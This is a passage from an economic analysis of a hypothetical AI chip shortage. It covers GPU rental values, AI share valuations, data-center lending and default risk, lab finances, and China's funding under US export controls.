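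The H100 rate is based on only two cards, so the true figure could easily be 3%, and five months of data can't show how often older cards fail. But even if 9% of chips failed permanently each year, the H100 in the drought example would be worth about $78,000. A defect shared by a whole chip model would be more dangerous. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) describes three rounds of repairs to that machine's 18,688 GPUs, including one to the circuit boards. In a drought, spare parts for such repairs might not exist.

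Customers' ability to pay is a much bigger limit. About 40 million H100 equivalents were probably running by late 2026, if Epoch AI's count of 16 million at the end of 2025 grew at the rate it estimates for all installed computing power. At $4.70 an hour each and 70% use, their computing time would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, more than the nine largest cloud companies' total planned capital spending for 2026. The $1.2 trillion includes chips that companies use themselves, but that use would still have to support enough revenue to justify the price.

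Revenue was lagging behind rents in late 2026. Paid use of AI models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), grew 79% from October to November, but average prices fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the falling prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. SemiAnalysis had argued in the spring that AI tools were worth five to ten times what they cost, which would leave plenty of room for higher rents.

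Both could be right, because customers pay little even for a service they value highly when suppliers compete on price. In a shortage, a lab with no spare chips would have little reason to undercut its rivals, so prices would probably rise. More efficient models would limit the increase by letting customers do the same job with fewer chips.

The labs' finances weaken the case for higher chip values. Labs pay part of their chip rent with investors' money, so high rents alone can't show that investors would stay. If investors left, the labs would bid less for chips and rents would fall. If a war caused the shortage, a recession would also reduce what other customers could pay.

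Governments could limit the gain too, by capping rents or requisitioning chips. A cap of $2.35 an hour would leave the H100 in the example worth about $41,400. That is roughly half its uncapped value in a drought, but well above the $24,500 it would be worth if newer chips kept arriving.

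## How far would AI valuations fall?

If investors thought the shortage would only delay growth, AI shares might lose only about a fifth of their value. They could lose half or more if investors stopped expecting that growth or permanently demanded a higher return. Scarcity rents, the extra profits companies earn when supply is short, would soften the fall, but usually not by much, because most of a fast-growing company's share price reflects profits expected many years away.

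A company's value has two parts:

value = *C*/*r* + value of expected growth

Here *C* is this year's cash flow after investment and *r* is the discount rate. The first part is what the company would be worth if its cash flow never changed.

### A delay compared with lost growth

If a company has an annual cash flow of 1, and investors expect that cash flow to grow 30% a year for five years and 4% a year after that, its future cash flows are worth about 59 today at a discount rate of 9%. Today's cash flow, continued forever without growth, accounts for only 11 of that. About 85% of the 59 comes from cash flows more than five years away.

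In the drought cases below, cash flow stays at 1 for three years before growth begins.

| What investors expect | Value at 9% | Value at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth starts at once | 59 | 35 |
| Three-year standstill, then the same fast growth | 48 | 28 |
| Three-year standstill, then an even chance of fast growth or only 4% | 33 | 20 |
| No standstill, but growth of only 4% from the start | 21 | 13 |

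The three-year standstill alone lowers the company's value by a little under a fifth, while losing the fast growth lowers it by almost two thirds. At a 9% discount rate, a standstill would have to last more than 18 years to do as much damage as losing the fast growth. Scarcity rents could make up for the three-year standstill only if they raised the company's cash flow to more than five times its normal level throughout.

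The discount rate matters about as much as growth does. A standstill with a 12% rate cuts the value by more than half, to 28. But this assumes investors demand 12% forever. If they demanded it only during the three years and then went back to 9%, the company would be worth about 44.

A lasting rise of that size seems more plausible in a war than in peacetime. The discount rate is roughly the yield on safe government bonds plus a premium for risk. Ten-year US Treasury bonds yielded 5.02% on December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), so a 9% rate includes a risk premium of about four percentage points. Yields fell that day as investors moved out of AI shares and into safer assets, though a weak jobs report contributed. Yields could also fall in a peacetime shortage, which would offset part of a higher risk premium. In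 a war, heavy government borrowing might push yields up while nervous investors demanded a higher risk premium.

The weakest part of the delay case is the assumption that growth would still be available after three years. Cheap open models might have destroyed the labs' profits by then, or customers might have settled for what they had. Investors would be more likely to keep expecting growth if they knew when chips would return, as they would under an export ban with an end date. If they gave fast growth only a 50% chance, the company would be worth about 33, or 43% less than before.

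### Nvidia's fall in autumn 2026

Investors lowered their expectations for Nvidia in autumn 2026, while its sales were still growing quickly. Jeremy Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*, calculates that its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's earnings per share, fell from 34 to 15 in about six weeks. The median since 2014 was 45. He thinks a ratio this low implies that investors expect Nvidia's profit growth to end soon.

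Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, while the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 17.9%. The cause wasn't a shortage of chips. In *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, Bomey (2026) blames declining confidence in AI, tightening credit and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. American regulators were also reportedly investigating Nvidia's accounts.

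Good results did not stop chip shares from falling. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, yet its shares lost 26% in November up to the 28th, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). McKeever (2026) notes in *Chip Stock Selloff Deepens in Asia, Extends to Europe and US* that chip shares also fell in mid-October despite strong earnings at TSMC and at ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

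This supports the example's main point that expectations can move a share price much more than current income does. It also means that if a drought began in December 2026, some AI shares would already be priced for little growth. Those shares would have less growth value to lose, but a few years of missing profit would take a larger part of their remaining value.

### Supply warnings and supply scares

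More than a year before this sell-off, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) listed material bottlenecks in power, data or commodity supply chains among the things that could harm valuations, particularly for companies whose expected revenue depends on heavy AI infrastructure investment. The committee did not estimate how far prices might fall.

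The committee did not mention chips by name. Three weeks later, the Bank of England staff paper *All chips in!* (2025) listed chip production as a possible bottleneck, though it described power as the most likely one. AI shares then made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The median AI share cost 31 times its expected earnings for the next year, compared with 19 times for the index.

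One past scare gives some idea of how markets react to news about chip supply. In April 2024, Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years interrupted production at TSMC, but the company's shares fell only about 1% that day. The factories restarted quickly, as investors had evidently expected.

Political threats have moved prices more. On July 17, 2024, investors reacted to reports of tighter American export rules and to an interview in which Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, questioned whether the United States should defend Taiwan for free. Nvidia fell about 7% and TSMC's American-listed shares about 8%. GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips in the United States, Germany and Singapore, rose about 7%.

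On December 7, 2026, Taiwan's main share index fell as much as 5% after Nvidia said it was reviewing whether certain shipments in Taiwan had complied with American rules. TSMC lost 3.5% and three smaller suppliers lost more than 9% each, according to Morningstar's *Taiwan Stocks Fall After Nvidia Says Re-Evaluating Shipments* (2026). Much of the fall may have had other causes. Nvidia had just disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and the Free Press Journal's *Taiwan Stock Market Crashes 5% As Nvidia Reviews Chip Shipments* also mentions a lower forecast for AI server shipments in 2027. Taiwan's market had been closed during Friday's sell-off in New York, so part of Monday's fall was probably a delayed reaction to it.

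These one-day moves cannot be scaled up to estimate how far valuations would fall in a prolonged shortage, because each reflected a small change in the chance of a serious disruption, mixed with other news. They are better evidence of which companies would lose and which might gain.

### Which companies would lose most

**Chip designers** would lose most of their income at once. In late November, Nvidia traded at 8.2 times its expected earnings for the next year, according to Phillips. If those earnings would otherwise have stayed level, three years without profit would cut the company's value by almost a third at a 9% discount rate, even if profits then recovered immediately. The loss would be larger if Nvidia had to pay for parts it could not use, or if its customers switched to designs that working factories could make.

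**Chipmakers with factories outside the affected area** might gain, depending on what caused the shortage. If TSMC could not operate, Samsung and Intel could charge much more for advanced production and slowly win over its customers. GlobalFoundries' shares rose in 2024 even though it can't make leading AI chips, which suggests that investors look for alternatives to Taiwan. Samsung and Intel would not get these benefits from an international ban on making AI chips. Memory makers could suffer even if their own factories were undamaged.

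**Hyperscalers** would probably fall less than the designers, because they have other profitable businesses and already own a great many chips. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple test of whether AI infrastructure pays for itself:

yearly AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure ÷ useful life + running costs + *r* × capital invested

Suppose a company has spent $100 billion on chips. If a shortage stretched their useful life from five years to eight, the company would need $7.5 billion less revenue each year to cover their cost. If investors became more cautious and raised the return they require, *r*, from 9% to 12%, the company would need $3 billion more. The chips would therefore still be easier to pay for. Buildings left empty for lack of chips would not be, because they would earn no revenue.

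**AI labs** depend most on investors' confidence, because almost all of their value lies in future growth and they need new money to fund it. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day of trading in November 2026 and closed the next day at $88.91, a drop of 23%, though its chip supply had not changed. A shortage would give established labs one advantage, because a new rival could not buy enough chips to catch up.

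**Companies that use AI** would pay more for it or wait longer for better models, but AI is a small part of costs for most of them. Some software companies might even gain if a drought delayed AI products that threaten their business. On December 4, most American shares outside technology rose while AI shares fell, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). The gainers included homebuilders and retailers, which the weak jobs report probably helped by reducing fears of higher interest rates. In a war drought, a recession would hurt nearly all companies that use AI.

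### Whether AI shares were overpriced

If AI shares cost more than the companies' likely profits justify, a shortage could make prices fall further than the example suggests. Suppose investors pay 74 for the company worth 59 because they hope to resell at a higher price. If a shortage ended that hope and delayed growth by three years, the price would fall to 48, a loss of 35% rather than 18%.

Wang and Chen explain that nobody can measure this excess directly because it is the gap between the market price and an estimate of fundamental value, which depends on uncertain assumptions about growth and risk. They propose combining five kinds of evidence: how exposed a company is to AI, its expected cash flows, the pattern of its share price, the amount of hype and new share sales, and whether its capital spending pays off. Their paper is a review and a research plan, so it contains no new estimates.

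In May 2026, Wang and Chen judged from the evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They saw the most risk in highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centers. Revenue better supported the valuations of leading chip companies. But they warn that customers may order twice as much as they need during a shortage, and that investors may wrongly expect scarcity profits to last forever. Either mistake would make a chip company look more valuable early in a shortage than it is.

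Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, test share prices alone. Their method estimates how each day's price depends on the previous day's:

*x*ₜ = *μ* + *δx*ₜ₋₁ + short-term effects + random error

If *δ* is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate. If *δ* is above 1, price increases lead to further increases, which the authors treat as a sign of a bubble. They re-estimate *δ* as new data arrive and date the start of a bubble when the test statistic stays above a threshold for two months. Unlike older tests, theirs allows for long periods in which prices swing more than usual.

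They applied the new test to 12 large technology and chip companies. It detected bubbles at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron that began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended in early 2026. Nvidia's bubble lasted from November 2023 to September 2024. The test detected no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. The choice of test matters a lot. For 2022–2026, an older method flagged 11 of the 12 companies, while the new one flagged six.

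The test can't distinguish a speculative bubble from explosive growth in profits. This is a serious problem for interpreting Micron's result, because its memory chips had become scarce and much more expensive. The result may only reflect how a shortage benefits a company that still has something to sell. A share can also fall after a bubble ends, as Nvidia's later did.

High prices for AI shares might be rational, according to Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), because the shares partly insure households against losing their income to AI. In his model, a sudden leap in AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less to spend. AI companies' dividends grow strongly in the same event, so households pay extra for the shares.

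Chen measures this with the price-dividend ratio, the share price divided by the yearly dividend. If the leap has a 0.5% chance each year and no chance of causing human extinction, the ratio is 15.5 for AI shares and about 11 for others. At 1% a year, it is 26.5 for AI shares and 13.3 for others. These ratios depend on parameters Chen chose and are not estimates of real insurance demand. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and he notes that one of its propositions, though not the one about prices, is wrong as written.

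The model can be extended to cover a hardware shortage. If the leap became impossible for three years and then had a 1% yearly chance again, the ratio for AI shares would fall from 26.5 to about 22, or 17%. If investors instead permanently lowered their estimate of the yearly chance to 0.5%, the ratio would fall by about 42%. As in the first example, which uses a very different theory of AI valuations, a temporary pause lowers valuations much less than a lasting change in investors' beliefs.

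### Growth without new chips

Optimists could answer that AI companies would keep growing during a shortage because better software would get more work from the same chips, raising revenue. This could hold at first. If software improvements tripled the amount of work the same chips could do each year, revenue would still grow about 30% a year even if the price of each unit of work fell 57% annually.

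But software progress would probably slow during a drought. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years if companies stopped adding compute and staff. If that is right, the threefold yearly gain in the example would shrink to about 1.7-fold near the end of a three-year drought. For revenue to grow 30% a year, prices could then fall by no more than 25% a year. Such growth still seems possible, since a drought would probably ease the price war between labs.

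Demand is the more doubtful part. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) credits the figure to the Wall Street Journal. Xinhua adds that revenue had barely changed in two months, while the industry was still adding chips rapidly, and that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, had met a muted response. Two months at one company during a price war is weak evidence, but it shows that more computing does not guarantee more income.

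Nesov suggests that if AI did not get much better, a winning company might have revenue of around $100 billion a year, comparable to today's technology giants. OpenAI would reach that in less than three years at 30% growth. To keep growing at that rate afterward, it would need models good enough to take over a significant share of human work. During a hardware shortage, those models would have to come from better software.

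Software gains could also hurt some AI shares. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that made investors question how much computing AI needed, and shares in many AI infrastructure suppliers fell. A similar advance during a hardware shortage would help labs but could hurt the companies that rent chips to them.

Even if the optimists were completely right about growth, valuations could still fall if investors demanded higher returns. With no pause in growth, a lasting rise in the discount rate to 12% would cut the value of the company in the first example from 59 to 35. That is a larger loss than three years without growth would cause at a discount rate of 9%.

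### A slump and a slower recovery

Investment might not return to its old level as soon as the chip supply recovered. Nesov describes a similar slump with a different cause, in which companies run out of money for larger systems before they run out of chips. He estimated that a leading training system would cost $22–28 billion in 2026 and that the cost was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would pay unless AI had already become a transformative commercial success.

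Once spending stopped growing, the computing power of the largest systems would increase only as fast as hardware got cheaper. Nesov estimates this growth at about 1.4-fold a year, compared with 3.55-fold during the boom. At the slower rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the roughly 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028.

In the comments below the essay, Nesov predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth in investment from a lower base. He expected many AI and cloud companies to go bankrupt or become irrelevant. These predictions were for a scenario in which training models to reason brings no broad new abilities and no other transformative advance arrives before 2045. He did not particularly expect that scenario but could not rule it out.

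He bases his argument that recovery would be slow partly on the dot-com crash. The largest projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the hyperscalers could each afford about $80 billion a year, only three to four times as much. But the four largest spenders averaged more than $50 billion each in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of more than $200 billion.

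A drought would at first be harsher than Nesov's slump, because the largest systems could not grow even 1.4-fold a year. But the recovery could be faster. In his scenario, investors stop because they have paid for enormous systems and the results disappointed them. After a drought, investors would not yet know whether the next generation of systems was worth buying, and those who still had money could try it as soon as the chips arrived.

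## Which lenders and companies would run out of money first?

Companies that had borrowed to build data centers and were still waiting for chips would run out of money first. Many of these are neoclouds or developers that build for them. Their lenders would take the earliest losses, while loans backed by chips that are already rented out would probably become safer. Most hyperscalers could hold out for years, and so could an AI lab with enough cash.

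### How AI companies borrow

Hyperscalers sell bonds under their own names. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade company bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Most of their bond debt is new. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), the five big American hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding dollar investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, but over 15% of the bonds issued in 2026 up to early May. A chip shortage would not directly stop them from repaying, because they can use the whole company's profits to do so.

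Weaker companies sell high-yield ("junk") bonds or borrow through private credit. AI companies accounted for 41% of American high-yield bonds sold in the first half of 2026, excluding those that refinanced older debt. The Bank of England quotes an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

Developers often borrow against leases that tenants sign before a data center exists. A separate project company usually owes the debt, so the lender depends on the tenant's lease and any guarantees.

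Chip designers provide some of those guarantees. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as something of a central bank for neoclouds. In August, Nvidia announced a $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The $105 billion may overlap with the $170 billion. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the about $35 billion owed by a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

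Chip-backed loans are secured by AI chips or by the contracts to rent them out. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips or collect the rent.

The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments total just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, and is not a forecast of losses. Much of it would disappear in a shortage, since most hardware orders would probably lapse. But it is hard to tell who would bear the remaining losses. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

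Most long-term AI debt has so far paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them. Lenders normally prefer buildings because chips lose value quickly. Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that when neoclouds fail, lenders will recover most from sites with power and grid connections, while the chips will sell cheaply as old inventory. In a prolonged chip shortage, lenders would recover more from the chips than from the sites, because there would be more data center space than chips to fill it.

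### From missing chips to default

Suppose a neocloud spends $4 billion on a building and its power supply and borrows $3 billion of that at 9% interest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A customer has agreed to rent the chips once they are running. Interest costs $270 million a year, and upkeep and minimum electricity payments cost another $100 million.

If the chips don't arrive, the customer owes nothing, because it agreed to pay only for computing. The neocloud then has to pay $370 million a year from a reserve meant for ordinary construction delays. A $400 million reserve would last about 13 months.

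It could break the terms of its loan before then. Lenders often set a minimum for the debt service coverage ratio:

coverage = cash available from operations ÷ (interest + repayments due)

If a loan's minimum debt coverage ratio is 1.2, the data center must earn $1.20 for every dollar of debt payments due. An empty data center earns nothing, so it fails the first test, which usually comes some time after the planned opening date. The lender can then demand early repayment or charge for a waiver.

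The neocloud would try to refinance. Builders commonly take out a short loan for construction and replace it with a longer one when the data center starts to earn money. In a hardware shortage, the data center would have no income to support a new loan, and lenders might not know when it would start earning. If the first lender seized the site and sold it for half of what it cost, it would recover $2 billion of the $3 billion it lent.

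The lender might do better to wait. If chips returned after three years and the site regained its original value of $4 billion, that would be worth about $2.8 billion today, after upkeep and at a 9% discount rate. A lender that trusted the date and didn't need the cash, for example to repay its own debts, would probably extend the loan. Otherwise, it would be more likely to sell.

Who takes the loss depends on the contract, so two identical buildings can carry very different risks. If a hyperscaler had leased the empty building for its own chips, it would normally still owe rent, so the developer could keep paying its lender and the hyperscaler would take the loss.

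Guarantees from chip designers would be least reliable in a prolonged chip shortage. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that the company's PORTS-Pike guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. A project that couldn't order chips might never qualify. Even if it did, Nvidia would have almost nothing to sell when lenders asked it to pay. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its third quarter, according to Technopolis News, so it could honor large guarantees at first, but lenders would have more reason to worry after two years without chip sales. Broadcom's guarantee has a similar weakness, though the company also has a large software business.

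### Refinancing was already difficult

If a hardware shortage began in December 2026, it would hit borrowers who were already having trouble replacing their loans. That October, the neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while high-yield investors were waiting for the American midterm elections to pass, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). That loan would fall due well before a multi-year shortage ended.

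Elon Musk wrote the same month that debt markets had "almost entirely" closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He expected mass failures and mergers among more than 200 neoclouds, as Feeley reports. Musk isn't neutral, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, but other reports also describe tighter credit. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, describes shelved neocloud bond sales and stricter loan terms, even when a hyperscaler guarantees repayment. These lenders were reacting to falling technology shares and local opposition to data centers, not to a lack of chips.

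Interest rates show which borrowers lenders trusted. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists a rate of 7% for a CoreWeave loan backed by a contract with Meta and 8.28% for a chip lease that relies on SpaceX's credit. Fermi, which is developing a power and data center project, paid 12.3–16.9% for loans on turbines and other equipment. The projects still waiting for money generally lacked something they needed, such as a final contract with Nvidia or an export license.

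Banks would probably be the first lenders in trouble, because they often make construction loans that they plan to sell to other investors. They were already trying to reduce their exposure in November, according to Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting. In one case, banks had failed for more than six months to sell $38 billion of construction debt for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle had leased. That figure comes from SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), an AI-written digest, so it may be unreliable. A prolonged hardware shortage would make such loans harder to sell, even when the tenant still had to pay rent.

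Heavy losses on these loans would not necessarily cause a banking crisis. Bank of England staff modeled a collapse of confidence in AI profits in which American share prices fell 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rose by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe government debt. British output fell by 2.2 percentage points, but British banks had withstood shocks of that size in earlier stress tests. The exercise did not include a war or a halt in chip supply, and it offers little evidence about American banks or private credit funds. Place (2026), in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?*, warns that losses at the banks that finance AI building could spread to the wider economy.

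### Loans on chips that already run

Chip-backed loans tend to be short. The equipment loans in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison last about four and a half years where the borrower itself promises repayment. One $2.6 billion loan to CoreWeave covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs, and CoreWeave must pay the rest. Under its lease, worth up to $51.3 billion, SpaceX must first put in 15% from its own funds. Banks and investors still value chips less highly as collateral than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

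The larger the share of a chip's cost that a lender finances, the less the chip's price can fall before the loan exceeds its value. In the example below, a chip again costs $40,000, and the borrower repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over five years. The chip loses 35% of its value each year with normal aging but keeps its original value in a drought.

| Share of cost financed | Owed after two years | Owed as a share of value, normal aging | Owed as a share of value, drought |
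|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $19,200 | 114% | 48% |
| 70% | $16,800 | 99% | 42% |
| 50% | $12,000 | 71% | 30% |

With normal aging, a lender that financed 80% of the cost would lose money if it had to sell the chip after two years. In a drought, the same lender could recover its money even if the chip's price fell by half. The drought column may understate the chip's value, because the H100 valued earlier, with its rent doubled, would still be worth more than twice its full value in normal times after two years of drought.

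Few lenders would be stuck with loans on chips that never arrived. CoreWeave, for example, uses delayed-draw loans, which pay out in stages as it buys equipment. If deliveries stopped, it would borrow less. Loans on the buildings meant for those chips would be a separate problem.

A valuable chip does not guarantee repayment. Because Meta's contract with CoreWeave is fixed, CoreWeave would earn no more from it if market rents rose. Higher rents would help the lender mainly if the customer stopped paying while investors were still funding AI, because someone else could then rent the chips for more.

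Lenders would also have to keep the machines working. In June 2025, xAI, Musk's AI company, borrowed $5 billion under a contract that lets lenders take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. McNulty (2026) points out in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that lenders can't easily assess the cluster's condition or the staff who know how to run it, and that its value depends on both. A shortage would probably make this less of a problem, because neoclouds with trained staff and empty buildings would be eager to take over working chips.

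The riskiest chip-backed loans might be those made during the shortage. Suppose scarcity pushed the price of a used chip to $80,000 and a lender financed 70% of it. The $56,000 loan would be more than the chip cost new before the shortage. If production resumed a year later, the chip might be worth far less than the borrower owed. Loans from before the shortage would be much safer, because borrowers would have repaid a large part of them by then.

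### How long could each company last?

**Hyperscalers** could last longest. They would save cash by not buying chips, and most have low debt and high credit ratings. The five big American companies have $820 billion of future leases. If those run for 15 years on average, the rent is about $55 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the four largest spenders might save in the illustrative drought. They could afford many empty buildings, though their shareholders would not like it.

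Oracle is the likely exception because it has borrowed so much. SnipVote reports that Oracle's credit rating is BBB−, the lowest investment grade. A downgrade would raise Oracle's borrowing costs and could force some investors to sell its bonds. It could also add risk to the loans that developers have taken out against Oracle's leases.

**Neoclouds** would fare very differently depending on how fast they had been growing. One might have $4 billion in yearly revenue and $600 million left after running costs and payments on its chip loans. If it also owed $780 million a year in interest and rent on unfinished sites, it would lose $180 million a year even with all its chips busy. If customers renewed a quarter of its contracts at double the price, its revenue would rise by $1 billion, leaving it with $820 million to spare. If all its contracts had three years left, it might fail before it could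 raise its prices.

A neocloud's failure wouldn't necessarily hurt all its lenders. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan for its Meta contract is mostly non-recourse, so the lenders can generally claim only the assets pledged for that loan. Loans like this could still be repaid while CoreWeave's ordinary bondholders took losses. Whoever bought a bankrupt neocloud's chips would probably keep them running, so a wave of bankruptcies might change who owned AI computing capacity without reducing it much.

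**Anthropic** entered the last months of 2026 with large cash reserves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's October filing for a stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Parekh adds that its revenue had overtaken its spending on compute.

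The filing also shows an $80.7 billion net loss on revenue of $16.3 billion, apparently for the same half-year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of the loss was an accounting effect that used no cash. Anthropic had sold convertible notes, which are debt that turns into shares, and had to record a larger liability as its shares became more valuable.

Anthropic's future bills are the larger concern. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes a thriving business with $441 billion in commitments, while Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, apparently because the two count different things. Anthropic's cash would cover about 16% of the larger figure. In a hardware shortage, Anthropic probably wouldn't have to pay for computing it never received, but it might still have to pay for data center space. For example, Cape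 Fear Advisors lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data center company TeraWulf, with delivery across 2027 and 2028.

Some of Anthropic's funding also depends directly on chips. Amazon has offered it a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute. If Amazon couldn't get enough chips, it might miss those targets, leaving Anthropic unable to borrow the money. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's November listing, so a three-year shortage starting in December 2026 would outlast it. Anthropic might not need the loan, though, because its $131 billion in cash could cover an extra $30 billion a year in shortage-related costs for more than four years.

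**OpenAI** looks more vulnerable, although outsiders know less about its finances. Its yearly revenue of about $50 billion only matches its compute commitments for 2026, leaving little or nothing for staff and other costs. It therefore probably needs new investment. Parekh reports that its listing is now expected in 2027. A drought could delay the listing or lower the price, and might also stop the PORTS-Pike campus from qualifying for Nvidia's guarantee. Microsoft or another large shareholder might help, but would probably ask for more control in return.

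### Could a drought help an AI lab?

A hardware shortage could save AI labs money, because they spend so much on keeping up with each other. If no lab could buy more chips, each could stop paying for larger systems without falling behind. Whether a lab saved money would depend largely on what it paid for the chips it already used.

The example below uses an imaginary lab whose revenue and compute spending would both double in a normal year. In the drought cases, the lab gets no additional chips, but better software and higher prices raise its revenue by 20%. All figures are in billions of dollars.

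| | This year | Next year, normal supply | Next year, drought with fixed chip rents | Next year, drought with half the rents doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Compute | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Staff and other costs | 15 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Cash flow | −15 | −20 | −5 | −30 |

If its rents are fixed, the lab loses far less than it would in a normal year and could nearly break even. If half its contracts came up for renewal at double the price, it would lose more than ever. Labs with long contracts would therefore have an advantage over labs with short ones. A lab that owned spare capacity or was backed by a hyperscaler would be even safer.

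The lab in the example also gives up $40 billion of revenue growth for a smaller loss. Lenders would welcome the trade, but shareholders who had paid for that growth might not. The labs would still compete in other ways, mainly by hiring researchers and getting more from their existing chips. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. If the other labs believe this too, they would spend much of what they saved on chips trying to build self-improving AI first.

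## What happened to private and public AI funding in China when chips were restricted?

Private investors put much less money into Chinese AI startups after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, but the decline had started earlier and had several other causes. A lack of chips temporarily held back spending by China's large internet companies in 2025, but Tencent, which publishes the best figures among them, spent more than ever in 2026. The Chinese state also put in more money, but mostly to build a domestic chip industry, and it did not take over AI development from private companies.

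China is the closest thing to a real test of how a lack of hardware affects AI funding, because export controls limited its supply of advanced chips while demand for AI kept growing. But China continued to get some chips, so its experience doesn't test the effect of a complete cutoff.

### How the controls changed

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the history up to September 2025. The main steps, including those since then, were:

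- **October 2022.** The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with each other at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.
- **October 2023.** New rules covered the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory.
- **December 2024.** The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own AI chips.
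- **April to August 2025.** The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April and reversed that decision in July, as Becher explains in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- **January 2026.** A new rule let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. The US government would receive 25%, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), also required independent testing of the chips in the United States.
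- **November 2026.** Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, and the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

The Chinese government caused some of the shortage in 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But around 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because the government, which wants companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

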